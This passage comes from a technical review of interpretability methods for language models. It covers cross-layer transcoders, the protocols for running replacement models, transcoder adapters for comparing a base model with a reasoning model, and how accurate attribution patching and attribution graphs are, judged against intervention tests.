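$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_i^\ell\rVert\, h_i^\ell\big)$$

where $w_i^\ell$ is the vector made by joining all the directions that feature $i$ writes, one for each layer it can reach, and $c$ is a constant. The first sum covers every layer, but the objective is still local, because each term compares activations at one layer.

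Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1 that write directly to all the later layers. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may be wrong. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The cross-layer version doesn't show this interaction, which may take place in the original model.

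The loss does little to prevent such shortcuts. Suppose an early layer of the model computes B from A, and a later layer computes C from B. A cross-layer feature that detects A could write B at the early layer and C at the later one. The error would be zero at both layers, but the feature would skip the step from B to C. A per-layer transcoder can't do this, because it has to produce C from the input to the later layer.

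The sparsity penalty even favours the shortcut. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while four separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. The tanh flattens for large values, so having a strong feature write to more layers adds almost nothing to the penalty. Matching activations at every layer is therefore weaker evidence of mechanistic faithfulness for a cross-layer transcoder than for per-layer ones.

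### How often the outputs match

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Larger transcoders matched more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

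The prompts were harder than average text because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to avoid tokens that almost any model would get right. The 50% figure is therefore hard to compare with others. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of Qwen3-0.6B, but on prompts from its own tasks.

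Tokens that are easy to predict can greatly raise the rate at which two models choose the same next token. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a reasoning model derived from it chose the same next token about 61% of the time, although they behave very differently. We need a baseline like this to judge whether a match rate on unfiltered text is high.

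Even on hard prompts, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor substitute for it. Researchers therefore usually add back the part of each MLP's output that the replacement misses on the prompt they are studying. This correction guarantees that the final output matches exactly, so they need interventions to test whether their explanation of how the features work is correct.

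### One sparsity budget for all layers

*Cross-Layer TopK* keeps the local loss but changes how many features each layer may use. An ordinary TopK rule gives every layer the same number, whereas the new rule pools the features of all layers and keeps the ones that would write the largest vectors. On Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, both versions had 360 active features per token, an average of 10 per layer.

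The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had the same budget, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained. When the layers shared a budget, training gave layer 16 about 14 features and the last layer fewer than one, since earlier features can also write to the last layer. Sharing the budget improved reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine.

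| Method | Active features | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, equal budgets | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| TopK, shared budget | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

The replacement score comes from attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. It is the share of influence on the prediction that passes only through features, not through reconstruction error. Average reconstruction error does not reliably predict this score. The shared budget raised the score more than its small gain in reconstruction would suggest. JumpReLU also scored higher than equal budgets despite much worse reconstruction, probably because it had more active features to carry the influence.

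The shared budget still goes to layers where it reduces squared error, which may not be the layers where accuracy matters most for the prediction. The last layers lost features, and few or no layers come after them to correct their errors. If errors there affect the output more than errors in the middle layers, the new allocation could lower average error and still make predictions worse. *Cross-Layer TopK* doesn't report how often the replacement model's output matches the original's, which would show whether this happens.

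A fixed budget also makes training faster, because the number of features to process is known in advance. Speed matters because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A 36-layer model needs 666, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders. The fixed budget and a more efficient division of work among processors together made each training step 2.9 times faster.

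Unexplained variance falls slowly as dictionaries grow. Doubling the total number of features lowered it by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for total features continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features. Making whole-model replacement accurate through scale alone would take a lot of compute, so the choice of objective matters.

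### Three ways to run the replacements together

When transcoders replace all the MLPs, someone has to decide what each one reads. In their 2026 comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols:

- In the *clean-input* protocol, each transcoder reads the activations of the original model, which runs alongside the replacement.
- In the *error-propagating* protocol, each transcoder reads activations that earlier transcoders have already altered. This is how a replacement model runs on its own.
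- In the *single-layer* protocol, one transcoder replaces one MLP and the rest of the model stays as it was.

If every transcoder copied its MLP exactly, all three protocols would give the same output. When the transcoders are imperfect, whatever is trained under one protocol may work only under that protocol.

This can happen even in a two-layer network whose residual stream is a single number. Each layer doubles the stream by adding a copy of it, so an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 4. Suppose the first transcoder adds 0.8 instead of 1, which leaves 1.8 in the stream. The second transcoder multiplies what it reads by $w$ and adds the result to the stream, so $w = 1$ would copy the second layer exactly. The table shows the final output for three values of $w$.

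| Second transcoder | $w$ | Single-layer | Clean-input | Error-propagating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Trained with clean inputs | 1.10 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 3.78 |
| Trained with errors passed on | 1.22 | 4.44 | 4.24 | 4.00 |

In the single-layer column, only the second layer is a transcoder. The exact copy gives the right answer only when it runs alone. The other two have learned to make up for the first transcoder's weakness, so each gives the right answer only under its own protocol. A loss on the final output favours this compensation, but a local loss doesn't, because it compares the second transcoder only with the second layer.

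### The matched comparison

Bushnaq and colleagues first compared VPD with transcoders trained on local MSE. VPD preserved the model's predictions better at the same sparsity, regardless of how they counted the active parts. They considered this comparison somewhat unfair because VPD trains on the final output. They then trained new transcoders with the same KL loss on the output as VPD, under each of the three protocols, and tested them under all three.

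The model was the four-layer transformer from the previous section, and each transcoder had 8, 16 or 32 active features. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders and for VPD. It gives only the best result where no others were reported.

| Method and training protocol | Same protocol | Different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean-input | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
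| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four together) |
| VPD | – | 0.32–0.42 (all three protocols) |

The original model's cross-entropy was 2.71, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 6.7% for the correct token. An increase of 0.18 lowers this to 5.6%, and an increase of 2.9 lowers it to less than 0.4%, so the transcoders with the best joint result became almost useless when they took one another's output as input. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

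Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the jointly trained transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. But a simpler explanation for part of the damage is that transcoders trained only on clean inputs can fail on altered ones, as any network can on unfamiliar inputs.

The transcoders trained singly help to distinguish the two explanations. They were also trained only on original activations, but running all four together raised cross-entropy by less than 1, so unfamiliar inputs alone need not cause an increase of 2.9 or more. Joint training probably makes the inputs less like the original activations. Under the clean-input protocol, no transcoder receives the altered residual stream during training, so the stream can drift far from its usual values as long as the attention layers and the final prediction still work. When the transcoders later run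 on that stream, their inputs are very unlike their training data. This differs a little from correcting a known error, as in the small example, but the transcoders still depend on the conditions in which they were trained.

VPD's results were far more stable, but it wasn't the most accurate method in every setting. With clean inputs, it raised cross-entropy by about 0.42, while transcoders trained for that setting raised it by 0.23 with 16 active features. When only one MLP was replaced, the individually trained transcoders were about twice as accurate as VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a faithful method to have this disadvantage, because a method that can adapt to one pattern of errors should do better on that pattern.

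They were testing their own method, however, under conditions that suited it. During training, VPD weakens random sets of parts in random sets of weight matrices, so it is trained under conditions similar to all three protocols, while each transcoder was trained under only one. VPD's stability could come from its use of the original weights, from its varied training, or from both. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of protocols would have been a useful control.

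The three-protocol test also leaves out locally trained transcoders, the most common kind, although Bushnaq and colleagues compared them with VPD in the first experiment. Since a local loss doesn't reward compensation, they might resemble the singly trained transcoders, which also learned one at a time from original activations. The result is therefore strong evidence against training a whole set of transcoders on the output under one protocol, but much weaker evidence against transcoders in general.

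End-to-end training also made the transcoders' features harder to interpret. In the odd-one-out test from the previous section, VPD's parts (without their small importance values) did about as well as locally trained transcoders and better than transcoders trained end to end.

### Agreement between training runs

The first section mentioned that per-layer transcoders agree less between random seeds when they train on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar gap for cross-layer transcoders:

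| Transcoder | Local MSE | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

This agreement between runs is not good evidence that the local loss describes the model more accurately. A method can give the same answer every time because its objective allows only one, even if that answer doesn't describe the model's computation. For example, principal component analysis finds essentially the same directions on every run, including directions the network never uses. In the small network from the first section, local SAEs with few features would keep finding the unused number $u$.

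A local loss should also give higher agreement because it leaves fewer directions unconstrained. The lower agreement between cross-layer transcoders may have a similar cause, since they can produce the same layer's output from features at many depths.

Agreement between runs is more convincing when something else supports the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these also matched one of the model's neurons. As described earlier, neuron features account for nearly all of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP's Jacobian. Most of the features found in both runs therefore correspond to something in the model, although transcoders may find neurons repeatedly because they are easy to copy.

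Low agreement between seeds is harder to interpret, because some of the freedom behind it may be harmless, as earlier sections explained. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD and end-to-end transcoders had similar agreement but very different stability across the three protocols, which supports some caution about relying on agreement. Anyone who wants to know whether an explanation will hold when conditions change will learn more by testing it under changed conditions than by comparing seeds.

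### Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

Another test is whether a larger dictionary finds new features or just splits the old ones. Bushnaq and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. They counted two features as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the features in the smaller transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one. For two VPD runs that also differed eightfold in capacity, the figure was 2.7%.

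This exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Different VPD runs agree poorly, so many parts may not have even one match above 0.5, let alone two. But the pattern held for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so the choice of threshold is less likely to have produced it. The nearly constant number of parts that VPD uses, discussed in the previous section, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching. The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they had.

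Splitting also occurs in much larger models. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. Someone who wanted to suppress the word, or monitor for it, would have to find the whole group of features.

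Neither result separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the method, because an ordinary transcoder has nothing like VPD's ablation losses, whether it trains on local error or on the output.

### Bridging losses

If transcoders fail because they were trained under only one protocol, training them under several should help. This is the idea behind the bridging losses mentioned in the first section. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) introduced them for a different purpose, to link an ordinary language model to a second model with few nonzero weights. Small networks called bridges translate between the two models' activations. Training runs the first part of one model, translates the activations at some layer, runs the rest of the other model, and penalises any difference from the original model's prediction.

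*Transcoder Adapters* applies this to transcoders. It studies how Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed when further training turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. At each of the 28 layers, the replacement keeps the base model's MLP and adds a transcoder $T$ for the difference:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

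The attention layers come from the reasoning model. No translation is necessary, because both models use the same residual stream.

Training combines four measures of error with equal weight. One is the KL divergence between the replacement's prediction and the reasoning model's. Another is the squared error in the residual stream at every layer, divided by the squared length of the original activation. The other two are bridging losses. Let $M_{>\ell}$ be the part of the reasoning model after layer $\ell$, let $\hat M_{>\ell}$ be the same part of the replacement, and let $a_\ell$ and $\hat a_\ell$ be their activations at that layer. The bridging losses are

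$$\sum_\ell \text{KL}\big(y, M_{>\ell}(\hat a_\ell)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_\ell \text{KL}\big(y, \hat M_{>\ell}(a_\ell)\big)$$

where $y$ is the reasoning model's prediction. The first section explained what the first of these would penalise. The second would penalise later transcoders that expect errors which original activations don't contain. Computing both at every layer would be expensive, so each training step picks one layer at random.

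With 28 layers, there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to choose which layers to replace. The bridging losses cover only those that switch once from one model to the other, but these include conditions close to the ones in which the transcoders of Bushnaq and colleagues failed.

### How well transcoder adapters work

The adapters reproduced most of the reasoning model's next-token choices:

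| Model | Tokens where the top choice differs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs | 28.5% |
| Adapter, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| Adapter, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Base MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row roughly shows the best result to expect from this training data, and the densest adapter came close to it. On four tests of mathematics and science, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added, and their answers were about as long as the reasoning model's.

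Small errors still mattered over thousands of tokens. The researchers cut off answers that had begun to repeat themselves. This happened to 0.2% of the reasoning model's answers, 3.3% of the densest adapter's and about 12% of the sparsest adapter's. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the sparsest adapter's rate was about 27%. Accuracy varied much less, perhaps because the adapters mostly broke down on problems they would have failed anyway.

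To test whether later transcoders compensate for the errors of earlier ones, the researchers replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. Every partial replacement gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all the layers. If later transcoders had been compensating, removing them should sometimes have made the prediction worse.

Two of these tests closely resemble the bridging losses, so good results on them are partly explained by training on those losses. Replacing a single middle layer is a more independent test because it switches from the reasoning model to the replacement and back, which the losses never do.

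The most useful experiment removed the bridging losses and kept the other terms. Squared error in the residual stream stayed very low, but KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when only the last layers were replaced. So even a loss that combines the final output with activations at every layer can leave transcoders dependent on one another. Some of the small remaining error must have fallen in directions that affect the prediction, as expected from the theory section.

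These results come from an easier problem than replacing whole MLPs. The base model's MLPs stay in place and perform most of the computation, which remains unexplained. This is why the adapters need at most about 10 active features per layer, while ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200. A full set of transcoders passes much larger errors to later layers, and bridging losses may help it less.

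The researchers also tested whether the adapter's features were useful for changing the reasoning model itself. They found about 5,600 features linked to words such as "wait" and "hmm". Removing these from the adapter shortened its answers by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of the four tests. On the fourth, AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same features at half strength in the reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. At full strength, the model's text became incoherent. The researchers suspect that the features were reading activations different from those they were trained on.

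## Intervention tests: how often local approximations mislead

The most direct way to check a local approximation is to change something inside the model and measure what happens to the output. Researchers have used such interventions to test reconstruction error, gradient estimates of a component's importance, and graphs that link features from layer to layer. The approximations are often accurate, but their accuracy depends heavily on which part of the model they describe and how large the change is.

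### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

MSE penalizes all errors of the same length equally. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether such errors also affect GPT2-small's output equally, by replacing residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original. The SAE reconstructions changed the output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer.

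Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Shrinking an activation without changing its direction had almost no effect, so the tendency of SAEs to shrink activations didn't explain it. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, so it didn't depend on errors at different positions in a text reinforcing one another. The SAE errors therefore seemed to point in unusually harmful directions, and Gurnee called them pathological.

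Alternatively, the random errors could have been unusually harmless. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500 of them, and the model ignores the rest. A random error puts about half its squared length into the ignored dimensions, so by the quadratic formula in the theory section, it should do about half as much damage as an SAE error of the same length confined to the other 500. The comparison would then make the SAE look bad even if nothing were wrong with it.

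Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this with a better baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. Such errors are larger in directions where real activations vary more. Earlier work had moved the original activation towards a random one, which also subtracts part of the original and so does extra damage.

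With the new baseline, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of sparsity levels changed the output about as much as the baseline errors did. The match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not settle why. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says the effect disappeared, which somewhat overstates these results.

MSE is no better a guide to the output after this reply, since SAE errors still do more damage than purely random errors of the same length. But the damage no longer suggests a defect specific to SAEs, because any error that follows the shape of the data would do about as much.

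### Longer errors and single features

Lee and Heimersheim also kept the direction of each SAE's error and varied its length from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at layer 6 are about 82 apart on average. The errors of local SAEs behaved much like the baseline at every length. For the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues, the output changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed rapidly. End-to-end training may therefore produce errors that are harmless at the lengths that occur in training but not at much larger ones.

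Another experiment took features that were not active anywhere in the text and added them to activations one at a time. All the SAEs' features affected the output more than purely random directions did, and features from sparser SAEs had larger effects. But among SAEs with about 27 to 31 active features, the end-to-end SAE's features had the smallest effect. The combined SAE's features also had less effect than the local SAE's when the added vector was short, but the difference shrank as the vector got longer.

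This is surprising because end-to-end training is supposed to find the directions that matter most to the output. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including less sensitive ones. They also note that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

Lee and Heimersheim's test may also understate the effect that the end-to-end SAE's features have inside its own reconstructions. The test adds the features to the original activations, but the SAE's reconstructions at layer 6 are only about a third as long. After normalisation, a feature of a given strength therefore counts for roughly three times as much in a reconstruction as in the original activation. The test also turns features on where they would normally be inactive, while the end-to-end loss trains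 them on texts where they are active.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tests whether sums of SAE features behave like real activations. GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions. Simple sums of SAE features did not reproduce this effect. Sums that copied some statistics of real feature activity came closer, but they lacked the plateau around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the output. An estimate based on small changes can easily miss what happens beyond the plateau.

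### Activation patching and its linear approximation

Researchers often want to know which components of a model produce a particular answer. They can find out by *activation patching*, which uses two prompts that call for different answers. They run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the second, and measure how much the answer changes. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the component's activations on the two prompts, and let $L$ be the measure of the answer, such as the logit of the correct token. The true effect and its linear estimate are

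$$\text{effect} = L(z') - L(z), \qquad \text{estimate} = (z'-z)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where the derivative is taken on the first prompt. Using this estimate in place of the real intervention is called *attribution patching*.

Attribution patching takes far less compute than activation patching, which needs a separate forward pass for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

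The estimate concerns the final output, so it is local only in that it is reliable for small changes, but patching often makes large ones.

Attention shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first has an attention score 8 higher than the second. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. What the head copies from there adds 6 to the correct answer's logit, and the second position adds nothing. If we remove whatever gave the first position its advantage, the weight falls to 0.5 and the logit falls by 3.0. But the derivative of the weight at the starting point is only 0.00034, so attribution patching predicts a fall of

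$$8 \times 0.00034 \times 6 \approx 0.016$$

The estimate is too small by a factor of nearly 190. The softmax is *saturated*, meaning the weight is so close to one that small changes in the score barely affect it.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for the steps after it. In the example, the exact change in weight is $-0.5$, and multiplying it by 6 gives the right answer. The correction applies to queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines an attention score, and takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

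They also identify a problem that arises when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the answer's logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1, but overestimating the second effect by 11% makes the total estimate almost zero. Their remedy repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Two effects that cancel in most of these passes will usually stop cancelling when one of them is blocked.

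### How well the estimates find important components

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, then patched them in that order and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in random groups, and the corrections usually improved it further.

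On Pythia-12B, many of the important components that the basic method ranked too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention pattern a lot, as expected from saturation. The evidence for cancellation is more mixed. The second correction improved the estimates most for three neurons. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, a clear sign of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

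Even the corrected method missed a small minority of components. Kramár and colleagues also give a way to check for them by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to put a statistical limit on the largest effect that could remain among those components.

This is good evidence that attribution patching can narrow a search. It is much weaker evidence that an individual estimate is accurate, because Kramár and colleagues compared rankings rather than sizes. They also did not count components that the estimate wrongly marks as important, since real patching would expose these, but someone who skips real patching would not catch them.

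### Integrated gradients on six tasks

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) studies the connections between components, called edges, instead of the components themselves. GPT2-small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. The aim is to find a *circuit*, a small set of edges that can perform a task when activations from a second prompt replace those on all other edges.

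Their method averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts, an application of the integrated gradients described in the first section. If we take five steps along the attention score in the earlier example, the predicted fall in the logit rises from 0.016 to 1.8, much closer to the true value of 3.0. Averaging also lets us use KL divergence as the measure of the answer. The plain gradient of KL divergence is useless here because it is zero when nothing has changed, where the divergence is at its minimum.

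Hanna and colleagues scored circuits so that 1 means the full model's performance and 0 means its performance on the second prompt. They compared circuits chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients and real patching:

| Task | Plain and integrated gradients | Real patching |
|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of an object | Both level off near 0.6 | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Choose "he" or "she" for a profession | Both exceed 0.8 | Better for circuits of up to 500 edges |
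| Complete a later year | Plain about 0.1 lower in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Name a capital's country | Plain at least 0.2 lower | No clear advantage |
| Match a verb to its subject | Plain fails completely below 1,000 edges | Avoids this failure |
| Name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds | Plain only halfway at 2,000 edges; integrated with KL near 1 | Lower than integrated with KL |

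On verb agreement, plain gradients gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needs. When Hanna and colleagues took circuits of 100 or 200 edges and removed the edges that no longer connected to the input or output, no edges remained.

Integrated gradients' estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the results of real patching on every task, always higher than that of plain gradients, but their total error was not consistently smaller. Plain gradients ranked the full set of edges better. Integrated gradients did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, where a mistake matters most.

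Real patching is an imperfect standard for circuits too. It measures each edge with the rest of the model intact, but the category task shows that the edges with the largest individual effects don't always work best together. Hanna and colleagues warn that the more successful circuit on that task might have left out components that hurt the model's performance. A circuit can therefore match the output well and still describe the model incompletely.

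They also tested the common shortcut of judging a circuit by how many components it shares with another. Overlap and performance were strongly correlated across nine tasks, but moderate overlap predicted performance poorly. For example, the circuits for capitals and categories shared 58% of the components found in either one. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories.

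### Accuracy by type of component

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a related quantity computed by treating some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

Holding the length fixed during normalisation can make attribution patching more accurate. Suppose a model divides an activation by its length, then reads the first coordinate. Patching the activation from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ lowers that reading from 1 to 0. But the derivative of $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ at $(1,0)$ is zero in both directions, so attribution patching predicts no change. Holding the length fixed at 1 gives the correct estimate of $-1$. Kramár and colleagues note that two activations often have similar lengths but different directions, in which case holding the length fixed should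 work well.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the recipient task. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for relevance patching:

| Model | Attention outputs | Residual stream | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
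| GPT-2 large | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Attribution patching was usually good for attention outputs, with a median correlation of 0.94, but the median was 0.69 for the residual stream and 0.50 for MLP outputs. Relevance patching was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but even its estimates were mediocre on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. With only one model of that size, it's hard to tell whether the cause is scale or something particular to Qwen2-7B.

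The high scores for attention are consistent with the saturation example because an attention head's output comes after the softmax. Patching the output therefore avoids the step that makes the approximation unreliable for queries and keys. The low scores for MLPs partly reflect the first MLP in GPT-2 small, which helps build each token's representation and is hard to approximate linearly. A few large values can dominate a correlation, so one badly estimated layer could lower it even if most estimates were reasonable.

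Estimates can also correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If every estimate were ten times too small, the correlation would still be 1. These tests patched the outputs of whole layers, while Kramár and colleagues studied single neurons and parts of attention heads. Patching a whole layer makes a larger change, so a linear estimate should do worse.

### Attribution graphs

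An attribution graph is meant to show how components work together on one prompt, not just which ones matter. It draws the links from the input tokens, through transcoder features, to the predicted token. Ameisen and colleagues set up the calculation so that every direct link is linear.

They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers that normalisation divides by. They then hold both fixed. Transcoder features stand in for the MLPs, so everything between one feature's output and another's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, its direct contribution to feature $t$ is

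$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths from one to the other. The contributions to a feature sum exactly to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

Suppose a feature receives 1.8 from an earlier feature, 0.4 from a token and 0.3 from elsewhere, and is active only if the total exceeds 1. When active, its strength equals the total, here 2.5. Removing the earlier feature lowers the total to 0.7, so the later feature switches off and its strength falls by 2.5, not 1.8. The link between the two features gives the exact change in the later feature's input, but not the change in its strength, which any effects further along depend on.

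The 0.3 from elsewhere could come from an *error node*. At each layer and position, an error node holds the part of the MLP's output that the transcoders failed to reconstruct, which is the correction from the previous section. The graph has no links into error nodes, so it can show how much an error contributes to the prediction, but not what in the prompt caused it. If removing a feature would also change the error, the graph doesn't include that effect.

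An explanation based on a few readable features can depend heavily on error nodes, which represent what the SAEs leave unexplained. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a similar method with SAEs on Pythia-70M to study how the model matches verbs to subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of its performance, but removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged that performance. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

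The graphs also need heavy pruning, since even a short prompt can produce millions of links. With Ameisen and colleagues' usual settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. It often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

### Testing the graphs by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output responded as predicted. They usually set each feature in a group to the negative of its original strength. The effects were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

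In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself in the last place but kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The test supports the claim that the paths are separate better than it supports a precise account of how they produce each digit.

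Two choices make these tests less demanding than they might seem. In the main test on an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues chose for each group the range of layers that most reduced the correct answer's logit. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the perturbations, as they had when building the graphs. The tests can support a link under the recorded attention pattern, but they can't show whether the model would have attended elsewhere if the feature had changed.

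This omission can hide an important part of the computation. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added the missing explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

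Links can also mislead when researchers generalise from one prompt to all prompts. The fixed weight between two transcoder features can be large even if the features are never active together, in which case it has no effect on real text. For a feature that predicts the names of games, many of the strongest weights were to features with no obvious connection to games. Weighting each link by how often and how strongly the two features are active together made the results much easier to interpret. But this correction can make links with very small weights look important, and it handles inhibition poorly.

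### Explaining a graph and explaining a computation

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that even a good explanation of an attribution graph does not explain the model's computation. Their own graphs link the weight parts found by VPD. Such a graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone.

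For example, suppose a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The unit is on only when both inputs are on. If both are on in the prompt, the graph shows a contribution of 1 from each and $-1$ from a constant. A unit that computes $a+b-1$ would have the same links. When both inputs are off, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives $-1$, but a graph of this prompt can't show that difference.

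The argument applies less strongly to transcoder graphs, because their features follow a known rule of adding up the inputs and applying a threshold. But the attention patterns and error nodes are recorded from a single prompt, and the graph has no rule for predicting how they would change on another. Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it further away.

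Bushnaq and colleagues still find attribution graphs useful as a rough picture of how information flows. They also tested their understanding more practically by editing a part of their small model that mattered mainly for emoticons. They changed the part's output to promote the letter "o", and the model became more likely to complete emoticons with "o". The edit changed predictions on unrelated text less than fine-tuning on 10 examples did, but fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. They suspect that the layer between the edited part and the model's output caused some of the unwanted effects. The task they chose also seemed unusually well suited to the method.

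### Which results are error rates

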